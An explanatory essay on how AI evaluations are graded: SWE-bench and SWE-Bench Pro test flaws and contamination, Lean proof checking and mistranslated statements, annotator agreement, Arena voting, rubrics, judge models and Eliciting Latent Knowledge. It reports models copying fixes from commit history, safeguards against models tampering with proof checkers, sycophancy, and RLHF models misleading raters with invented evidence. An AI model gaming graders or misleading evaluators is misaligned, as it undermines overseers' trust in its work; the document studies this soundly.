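The best-known benchmark of this kind is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Its tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report bugs or request features there in "issues", and developers propose changes in "pull requests", which a project's maintainers can merge into the official code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and dropped any task in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

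The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It writes a patch, which is a file of edits, without seeing the tests. The grading program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass once a developer has fixed the issue. They check whether the patch solves the problem.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the fix. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else, and the median task has 51 of them.

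A patch succeeds only if it passes every test, so partial fixes count as failures (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026). The human-written fix, known as the gold patch, shows that a solution exists, but the model's patch doesn't have to resemble it. The target is code that resolves the issue, and the tests are the reference used to judge it.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the SWE-bench tasks. Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task. In August 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed the review. By early 2026 the best score on this set was 80.9%.

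### Tests that reject correct code

Progress had slowed by then, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
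|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the solution that the task never states | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the task never requests | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 7 | 5.1% |

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 found hard, so 59.4% isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and nobody audited the other 362. Still, a model that could pass none of those 82 would score at most 83.6%, barely above what models had already reached.

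One of the flawed tasks comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, and a user filed an issue complaining that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes that tell a reader what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. Suppose a model fixes the diagrams correctly but calls its function `read_hint`. The model fails the task because Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an error before testing anything.

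In another case, a developer fixed three problems with a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, in a single pull request. The benchmark's task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Both developers wrote their tests to check their own changes, and neither did anything wrong. The benchmark uses those tests to judge solutions the developers had never seen.

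### When the model remembers the fix

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from later versions of Django, the web software the task was about.

SWE-bench is vulnerable to this kind of contamination because its projects are public, and developers train models on public code. The training data may include both the gold patch and later versions of the code that contain it. Strict tests make the problem worse because they fail a model that writes its own solution but uses the wrong name, and pass one that reproduces the original solution from its training data.

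To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each task, and had it spend up to 15 turns trying to get three other models to produce the same details. A judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash produced the bug description and the exact fix, including line numbers, when given only a task's ID. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so it's unclear how much of any model's score came from memorization.

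A memorized patch still repairs the software, but it doesn't show how well the model would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports a best result of 19.25% on newly collected issues, at a time when top systems were scoring over 60% on SWE-bench Verified. The new issues may have been harder. However, the best system did better on new issues from projects that SWE-bench had used (22.96%) than on those from other projects (18.89%), even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. This is some evidence that developers had fitted their systems to the benchmark.

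Jimenez and colleagues had checked for such an effect in the original study by comparing tasks from before and after the start of 2023. They found little difference for most models, but the models solved so few tasks from either period that the comparison could hardly have detected an effect.

### Tests that accept incorrect code

Tests can also be too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a task to change how Django passes a database password to another program. That program accepts only text, so the human-written fix converts the password to text first. The original test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that passed without the conversion. Those patches would fail for a user whose password was stored as the number 12345.

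To find more cases like this, the researchers had a language model write tests for code that the human fix affected but the existing tests never ran. Then they had it write patches that looked plausible but were wrong, and added tests to catch those that got through. They ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, all from the 30 highest-ranked systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top system fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place.

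Some of these rejections may be debatable. As Yu and colleagues summarize it, the Django issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so an engineer using OpenAI's categories might object that the new test requires a detail the issue doesn't state. The stronger test seems fair here, because the developer who wrote the human fix thought the conversion was necessary. But a language model wrote the new tests, and how many of the 2,184 patches are wrong depends on how much a programmer should infer from a short request.

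Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted patches can cancel out in the overall score. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks. If the tests reject 10 of its correct patches and accept 10 of its incorrect ones, it still scores 70%, even though a fifth of the grades are wrong. Using those grades as training rewards would reinforce the incorrect patches that passed and discourage the correct ones that failed.

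### Did SWE-Bench Pro solve these problems?

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng and Da (2025) had introduced this harder benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro*, with 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and described it as human-verified and resistant to contamination. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

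OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, after auditing the public tasks. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and two separate reviews then examined them. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249, or 34.1%. The flaws were mainly of four kinds:

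- **Overly strict tests** require details that the task doesn't specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task asks for one space and the hidden test expects two.

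The reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent review chose in 4.1%. Lenient tests may be easier to miss because nobody has a reason to investigate when a model passes.

The pass rate of 80.3% is suspicious. It amounts to about 587 tasks, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound ones, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken. Low-coverage tests can explain about 69 of those. For the rest, the model may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have known the answer. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models copied the solution from the project's commit history (the record of its past changes), which they could do without having memorized it.

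OpenAI called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, but it did not name a replacement. It had earlier praised GDPval, in which trained reviewers grade the work.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

Even a perfect set of tests would check only how the code behaves, but maintainers also care whether other people can read and maintain it. METR, an organization that studies AI capabilities, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

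The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so their decisions are a noisy reference too. To allow for this, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 50%. Even after adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

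Some of those patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had wrongly accepted them. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Those rejections aren't evidence of errors in the tests, which were never meant to measure style. The 24-point gap therefore combines errors in the tests with a difference between what the tests measure and what maintainers require.

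Because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so current models may do considerably better.

The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. This result may differ so much from OpenAI's audit because OpenAI had deliberately picked tasks on which a model kept failing. With only 27 issues, the true rate could also be as high as 19%.

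### What does a proof checker guarantee?

A software test tries particular inputs, such as the password "secret", while a mathematical proof can cover every case, and a proof checker can confirm that it does. The most widely used checker in recent AI research is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from axioms, definitions and previously proved results. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, so nobody needs to check the proof by hand.

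Graders need some precautions against cheating. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, test models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. A separate program called Comparator then checks several things:

- The theorem must be identical to the graders' own copy, and so must every definition it depends on. Otherwise a model could redefine "prime" in a way that made the theorem trivial.
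- The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an author leave a gap in a proof.
- The kernel must accept the whole proof again in a clean environment, in case the model tampered with its own copy of Lean.

Lean's kernel is software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept an invalid proof of that theorem. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

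Proofs written by AI and checked by machine settled major open problems in 2026. Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1931.

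For the first two results, contributors to a public collection had written the formal statements before the solutions existed, so nobody could adjust the statements to fit the proofs. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the collection, which Google DeepMind maintains and which now has 7,559 statements.

Memorization is less of a problem for proofs than for benchmark scores, because a memorized proof is still valid, though it is weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself. Adamczewski and Bloom chose open problems because their solutions could not be in the training data. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 within the benchmark's budget of $300 per problem, and four other models solved none. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because a model may find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean, particularly if Lean's library lacks results that the argument needs.

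### Does the formal statement match the question?

*Formal Conjectures* describes acceptance by the kernel as "an indisputable ground truth". Apart from possible bugs, this is true for the formal statement. But mathematicians usually ask questions in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate them into formal statements. The collection's contributors have corrected 291 mistranslations so far.

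One was a definition meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5. The Lean version required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. But in Lean every polynomial has a coefficient for every power, and those above the highest power that appears are zero. The example fails because its coefficient of x³ is 0, which is even, and every other polynomial fails for the same reason.

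With that definition, a model could prove that polynomials with odd coefficients have any property, because no polynomial satisfies the definition. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would establish nothing about the polynomials the mathematician had in mind. The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only up to the highest power that appears.

Like a software test, a mistranslated statement can make a capable model fail or let a model pass without understanding. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the standard theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1) reaches a maximum. One translation omits the condition that the set isn't empty. This makes the statement false, because an empty set has no point where the function could reach a maximum, so even a model that knows the real theorem can't prove it. Another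 translation says only that for every point, some point has a value at least as high. This is trivially true because the two points can be the same, so a model could prove it without understanding the theorem.

An audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures* found 14 that didn't match their source. Four were impossible to prove, three were weaker than intended, and seven differed slightly but were at least as hard as the originals. With so few errors, scores on the set are probably still useful. But when the goal is to prove a single famous conjecture, one mistranslation can make the result worthless.

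Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and solved nine. One problem concerns a set A of whole numbers for which the sums of two members have positive "density", meaning roughly that they make up a positive share of all whole numbers. The question is whether A can always be divided into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density.

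The answer depends on what "density" means. The share of numbers up to N that belong to a set may settle down as N grows, or it may keep rising and falling. Adamczewski and Bloom describe what happened under three readings:

| Reading of "density" | Answer |
|---|---|
| The share settles at an exact value | No, as the AI system proved |
| The highest level to which the share keeps returning | Yes, as the AI system also proved |
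| The lowest level to which the share keeps returning | Still open |

Both proofs are correct. The kernel can't determine which question Erdős was asking, and the editors of the problem list adopted the second reading only after the system had answered the first.

Erdős also asked some questions in more than one form. In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle proved a Lean statement of problem 124. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the list, confirmed in a discussion among Lean users (Lean Zulip, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, 2025) that Erdős had asked the question in that form in at least one place. But an earlier paper contained a harder version, which the proof didn't appear to address.

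Mathematicians have ways to catch mistranslations. *Formal Conjectures* includes more than 2,000 small test statements, many of which check a definition against cases with known answers. Trying to prove that 3x² + x + 5 has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition immediately. DeepMind also runs automated provers on the collection, and people inspect the result when one succeeds. Most of these successes reveal a mistake in the statement.

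Language models can help check whether a formal statement matches its source, but they aren't yet reliable enough to do it alone. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models on this task with 197 examples from 18 Lean projects. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right on 82.7%, while answering "no match" every time would have scored 56%. The labels may also contain errors, because GPT-6 Astra proposed them and a person decided only the cases where its answer was uncertain. Qiu and colleagues also cite a paper in OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics that requires a two-dimensional object. The Lean version omits that requirement, as its documentation acknowledges.

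For *FrontierMath Erdős*, a program translated 18 of the 68 conjectures into Lean. Bloom read each translation before any model attempted them.

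## Can human judgement be the standard?

Software tests and proof checkers work only for outputs that somebody can specify formally. For a summary, a piece of medical advice or a letter of complaint, evaluators usually ask people, either for facts or for their preferences. An evaluator who asks a doctor whether a chatbot's answer contains a mistake wants the medical facts, which the doctor may get wrong. A company that asks customers which of two writing styles they like wants to know their preference, and customers can hardly be wrong about that.

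### The question decides what is measured

In the earlier example, a museum leaflet says a bridge opened in 1931, but it opened in 1932. Annotators compare two answers to a visitor's question about the opening year, "1931" and "1932".

| Question to the annotator | Correct verdict | How an annotator can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is true? | 1932 | By not knowing the date or not looking it up |
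| Which answer does the leaflet support? | 1931 | By misreading the leaflet |
| Which answer do you prefer? | Whichever the annotator prefers | By pressing the wrong button, or by missing something they would have cared about |

Annotators sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) had people mark which medical relation a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence mentioned the first physician to identify "the relationship between" hemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked it as saying that hemophilia causes the disease, because they knew this was true. Lay workers read the sentence more literally and marked no relation. Across all the relations, the lay workers were right 81% of the time and the experts 79%, so medical expertise gave no advantage on a question about wording.

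Evaluators also have to decide how to combine the verdicts. For *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators judged whether a source supported each sentence of an answer, with up to six votes per item. The whole answer then received the strictest label given to any of its sentences. This rule makes sense if one unsupported sentence spoils an answer, but it makes long answers more likely to fail.

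### How much do annotators agree?

Evaluators who use people as instruments usually check them against one another. Raw agreement can look better than it is, since two people who flipped coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each accept half of 100 answers, and they agree on 80. By chance, both would accept 25% and both would reject 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

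The same raw agreement can give a very different kappa. If both annotators accept 90% of the answers, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, so agreeing on 80% gives a kappa of −0.11.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), a study of medical chatbots, had two medical experts review each of 114 passages. The experts agreed on 81% of them, but their score on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.05. They had marked nearly every passage as containing an error, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. The study used passages that somebody already suspected, which partly explains the imbalance. The low score means the experts' agreement is weak evidence that they were right, though it doesn't show that they were careless.

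Conversation is also hard to judge consistently. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to compose dialogues, then had models write alternative versions of individual turns. Five annotators compared each version with the human one for content and style, and judged whether it was a reasonable reply. All five agreed on only about 25% of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33.

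Full agreement among five people is a demanding standard. If each independently chose the more common of two labels 75% of the time, all five would agree on only 24% of items. But the kappa is also low, so a single annotator's verdict on one of these replies is not very reliable.

### Is disagreement a mistake?

Aroyo and Welty argue that disagreement among annotators is often information about the item being labelled. One of their example sentences reads, in part, "With antibiotics in short supply, DDT was used" against the insects that spread typhus. Annotators disagreed about whether this expresses that antibiotics treat typhus, which a reader can infer but the sentence doesn't state. Nobody disagreed about another sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, so the amount of disagreement distinguished the vague sentence from the clear one.

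When annotators disagree, the usual remedy is to write more detailed instructions. Aroyo and Welty found that this raises agreement without improving the labels. One project told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence saying Monica Lewinsky left the nation's capital to escape the chaos counts as placing her there.

They also claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which is too strong. Readers can reasonably disagree about what a sentence means, but whether antibiotics cure typhus doesn't depend on how many people believe they do.

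Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, such as slips of attention, from "human label variation", in which more than one label is plausible. A single correct label makes sense for the capital of Italy, but often not for whether a comment is toxic. Plank wants researchers to publish every annotator's label so that others can study the variation. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from 2020 to 2025, also object to treating disagreement as technical noise.

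It is hard to tell variation from error from the labels alone. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators explained their labels and later judged the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error only if none of the annotators who chose it still accepted their own explanation. This catches slips, but not mistakes that an annotator sincerely believes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two human preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples. Pure annotation error accounted for less than a quarter of those cases.

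### The case for adjudication

Some disagreements have a right answer, and the majority may miss it. Cecil and Freedman asked medical professionals, students and AI researchers to find factual errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. At least two people read most answers. These readers agreed that 1,741 passages contained a claim, but they unanimously found an error in only six of them.

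The researchers then sent the passages on which readers disagreed, along with others that GPT-5 had flagged, to two groups of adjudicators. One group was made up of medical experts, and the other of fact-checkers who had to find published evidence. Both groups confirmed errors in most of the passages. The original readers had individually caught only about 20% of the confirmed errors, and some of the errors they missed were serious.

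A distribution of votes would be misleading when some readers have missed an error. If four readers overlook a wrong dose and one notices it, the four don't hold a second valid interpretation.

Adjudication didn't settle everything, though. When two fact-checkers reviewed the same passage, they agreed only 67% of the time. The adjudicators had also read comments from the earlier readers and GPT-5, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them.

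Adjudication is better for questions of fact, while keeping all the votes is better for questions about how people interpret or value something. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) distinguishes "prescriptive" annotation, which enforces one standard, from "descriptive" annotation, which records people's differing views. It recommends choosing one and documenting the choice.

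### Three votes against two

In natural language inference, annotators decide whether a statement is definitely correct given some context, definitely incorrect, or neither. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, looked at what happens to narrow majorities when many more people vote. They collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 examples on which only three of the original five annotators had chosen the winning label.

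The majority label changed for 25% of the examples from one dataset and 32% from the other. Two examples that had originally split three to two turned out very differently:

- The context describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is falling to safety. The new vote was 50 to 50 between "correct" and "neither".
- The context describes a woman wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. The original majority chose "correct", but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither".

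More votes revealed a near-consensus about the headphones but not about the parachute. Five votes were too few to tell the two cases apart. If 60% of a population favors a label, five people drawn at random will give the majority to another label about 32% of the time. Aroyo and Welty found that they needed at least 15 workers per sentence before the spread of answers stabilized.

The choice of reference also affects which model looks best. Suppose an item has three votes for "correct" and two for "neither", and three models assign these probabilities:

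| Model's probabilities ("correct" / "neither") | Verdict by majority label | Log loss against the majority label | Log loss against all five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | Right | 0.74 bits | 0.97 bits |
| 95% / 5% | Right | 0.07 bits | 1.77 bits |
| 40% / 60% | Wrong | 1.32 bits | 1.09 bits |

The overconfident second model has the lowest loss against the majority label and the highest against the full set of votes. If the aim is to predict how people will read the sentence, loss against the full set of votes is the better measure. If the item has a factual answer that two annotators got wrong, a model deserves no credit for assigning 40% probability to their answer.

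### How preference voting works in Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by asking the public which answers they prefer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. Arena reported more than 82 million votes in 2026.

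To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model one score. If models A and B have scores a and b, then:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A program chooses the scores that minimize the log loss on the actual votes. The scores let Arena compare models that have never been matched against each other. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time.

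That prediction can fail, because a single score can't represent every pattern of preference. Voters might favor A over B, B over C, and C over A, perhaps because the models have different strengths. The formula would still rank the three or tie them, which would hide the cycle.

Arena's scores measure what its voters prefer more directly than they measure which answers are correct. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check 160 comparisons for each of two pairs of models, spending three to five minutes on each comparison. The students agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The students also chose the stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, more often than the public did, which suggests that casual voting understates some differences in accuracy.

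Chatbot Arena's voters don't represent everybody. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different pools of annotators disagree substantially about individual items, although a small leaderboard can hide this.

### Voters have become harder to please

A preference between two answers also doesn't show whether either is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% across all the votes studied, and on the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the densest data, from 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

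The voters themselves probably became harsher. Individual voters gave harsh verdicts more often over time, even after the researchers controlled for the language and difficulty of the requests. The researchers can't see the text of the requests, so they may have missed some change in what people asked, but the most natural explanation is that people got used to better models.

An evaluator who collects "acceptable or not" ratings in different years could therefore conclude that an unchanged model has got worse. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by using votes from the same month on other unchanged models as a baseline, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

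### Style, flattery and persuasion

Raters respond to how an answer looks as well as what it contains. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Arena researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for the differences in length and formatting between two answers. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena publishes rankings with and without this "style control", according to *chatbot arena* (2026), a guide by the chatbot vendor Botnation. The correction is imperfect because extra length sometimes makes an answer better.

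Developers can also tailor a model to the voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena that differed from the one it released. Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made clear it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before that release. Choosing the best of many noisy scores exaggerates a model's quality even without tailoring.

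Flattery is a more serious problem because it can conflict with accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become too flattering. The company later acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that users in its small-scale tests had seemed to like the update.

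A model trained to win approval may learn to make its mistakes harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. The researchers gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers about a long story or solutions to programming problems, and compared their verdicts with known correct ones.

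After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 on the programming problems. The trained models supported some wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and some of their wrong programs were harder to read.

The time limit matters because a reviewer with a whole afternoon would catch more mistakes, but raters who produce training data usually work quickly too. The models learned to mislead because they were rewarded for approval, even though nobody had instructed them to do so.

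### Do expert rubrics help?

A rubric replaces one overall impression with a list of specific criteria. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion applies to one conversation and carries positive or negative points. A model's score for a conversation is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn.

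Suppose a user describes signs of a stroke. A rubric might award 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the symptoms began, and deduct 8 for suggesting that they wait. An answer that recommends an ambulance but doesn't ask about timing gets 10 of the 15 possible points, or 67%. A reply that advises waiting loses 8 points, and gets none for being warm or confident.

The criteria are easier to check than overall quality, and a reader can see why an answer lost points. However, physicians still decide which criteria to include and how many points each is worth. A long answer also has more chances to satisfy the positive criteria. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, which was far from perfectly.

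OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relies more on overall judgment. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include preparing a legal brief or an engineering plan. Professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons, and later models have done much better.

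For work of this kind, an experienced client's preference is close to what the evaluation should measure, but a neat spreadsheet can contain a wrong figure that the client discovers only after relying on it. The experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time, so it takes many comparisons to establish a small lead on this test.

### Judge models without a reference

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a judge model to choose the better of two answers. Without an answer key, the choice depends on the model's own standard of quality, which evaluators usually test by comparing its choices with human ones. In Chiang and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the graduate students 76–81% of the time, about as often as the students agreed with each other.

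This kind of validation is circular if the human labels are themselves in doubt. A judge that shares the annotators' weakness for long answers gains credit for it, while a judge that notices an error they missed loses credit. Cecil and Freedman's study shows how large the effect can be. They graded GPT-5 as a detector of medical errors against two sets of labels:

| Reference labels | Share of GPT-5's flags that counted as correct |
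|---|---|
| Passages on which all the first readers agreed | 2% |
| The same kind of labels, with disputed passages adjudicated | 90% |

GPT-5 gave the same verdicts in both cases. A hospital using the first set would have dismissed it as a source of false alarms. The second figure probably makes GPT-5 look better than it is, because its own flags helped determine which passages went to adjudication.

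How human labels are combined also affects measured agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three human coders individually, then with the coders' majority vote. Using the majority vote raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.08 on average, with no change to the models or the texts. Judges do best where people find the task easy. In Subasic and colleagues' study, one judge matched the most common human label on 93% of the items where all five annotators agreed, but on only about 76% where no label had a majority.

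Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tried to test LLM judges without human labels. They showed each judge every pair from a set of six answers, in both orders. A sound judge should give the same verdict in both orders, and it shouldn't prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 models, gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of the pairs when the answers came from models of different ability, and on 25% when one model had written all six. Having the judge write a rubric before it was shown the pairs reduced such conflicts by about 16%.

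Human judgements of the two orders conflicted on 15% and 33% of the pairs in the same two tests. A different person judged each order, so these figures include ordinary differences of opinion, whereas Gemini judged both orders itself. The figures therefore don't show that people are less consistent than Gemini.

A consistent judge can also be inaccurate. A judge that always picks the longer answer would pass both checks. Feng and colleagues report that consistent judges tend to be accurate, but their evidence comes from two benchmarks with labeled answers, so the case for the method still depends on labels.

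Another option is to combine several judges and estimate how far to trust each. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) add a reliability term to the Bradley–Terry formula. They divide the difference between two answers' scores by a number specific to each judge, which is larger for judges with noisier preferences. They estimate the scores and these numbers together, without human labels, and the resulting rankings matched human ratings better than a simple average did. The method can discount an erratic judge, but it cannot detect a bias that most of the judges share.

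### Outputs that people cannot check

All of these methods assume that somebody can eventually recognize a good answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens when nobody can. It describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have inferred this in order to predict the image, but a person watching the screen would see nothing wrong.

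The developers want to know whether the diamond is still there. They could train a "reporter", an additional part of the system that answers questions, on cases that people have labeled. Two quite different reporters would fit those labels:

| What happens | What a person would believe | Reporter that states what the system knows | Reporter that predicts the person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond is there | "It's there" | "It's there" |
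| A thief takes the diamond in view of the camera | It's gone | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it and covers the lens with a picture | It's there | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

If the developers discard anything they are unsure about, the training data contains only cases like the first two, and both reporters get perfect scores. If a case like the third is included with the label people would give it, training favors the reporter that predicts what people believe. Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't help. The problem is worse than a shortage of careful annotators, because wrong labels can be entirely reasonable given what the annotators can see.

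Christiano and colleagues described how each of a series of possible training methods could fail. They were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so these failures don't show that ordinary training would produce the wrong reporter. Whether it would is an empirical question, which researchers can study only in cases where they have the correct answer and the people or probes involved don't.

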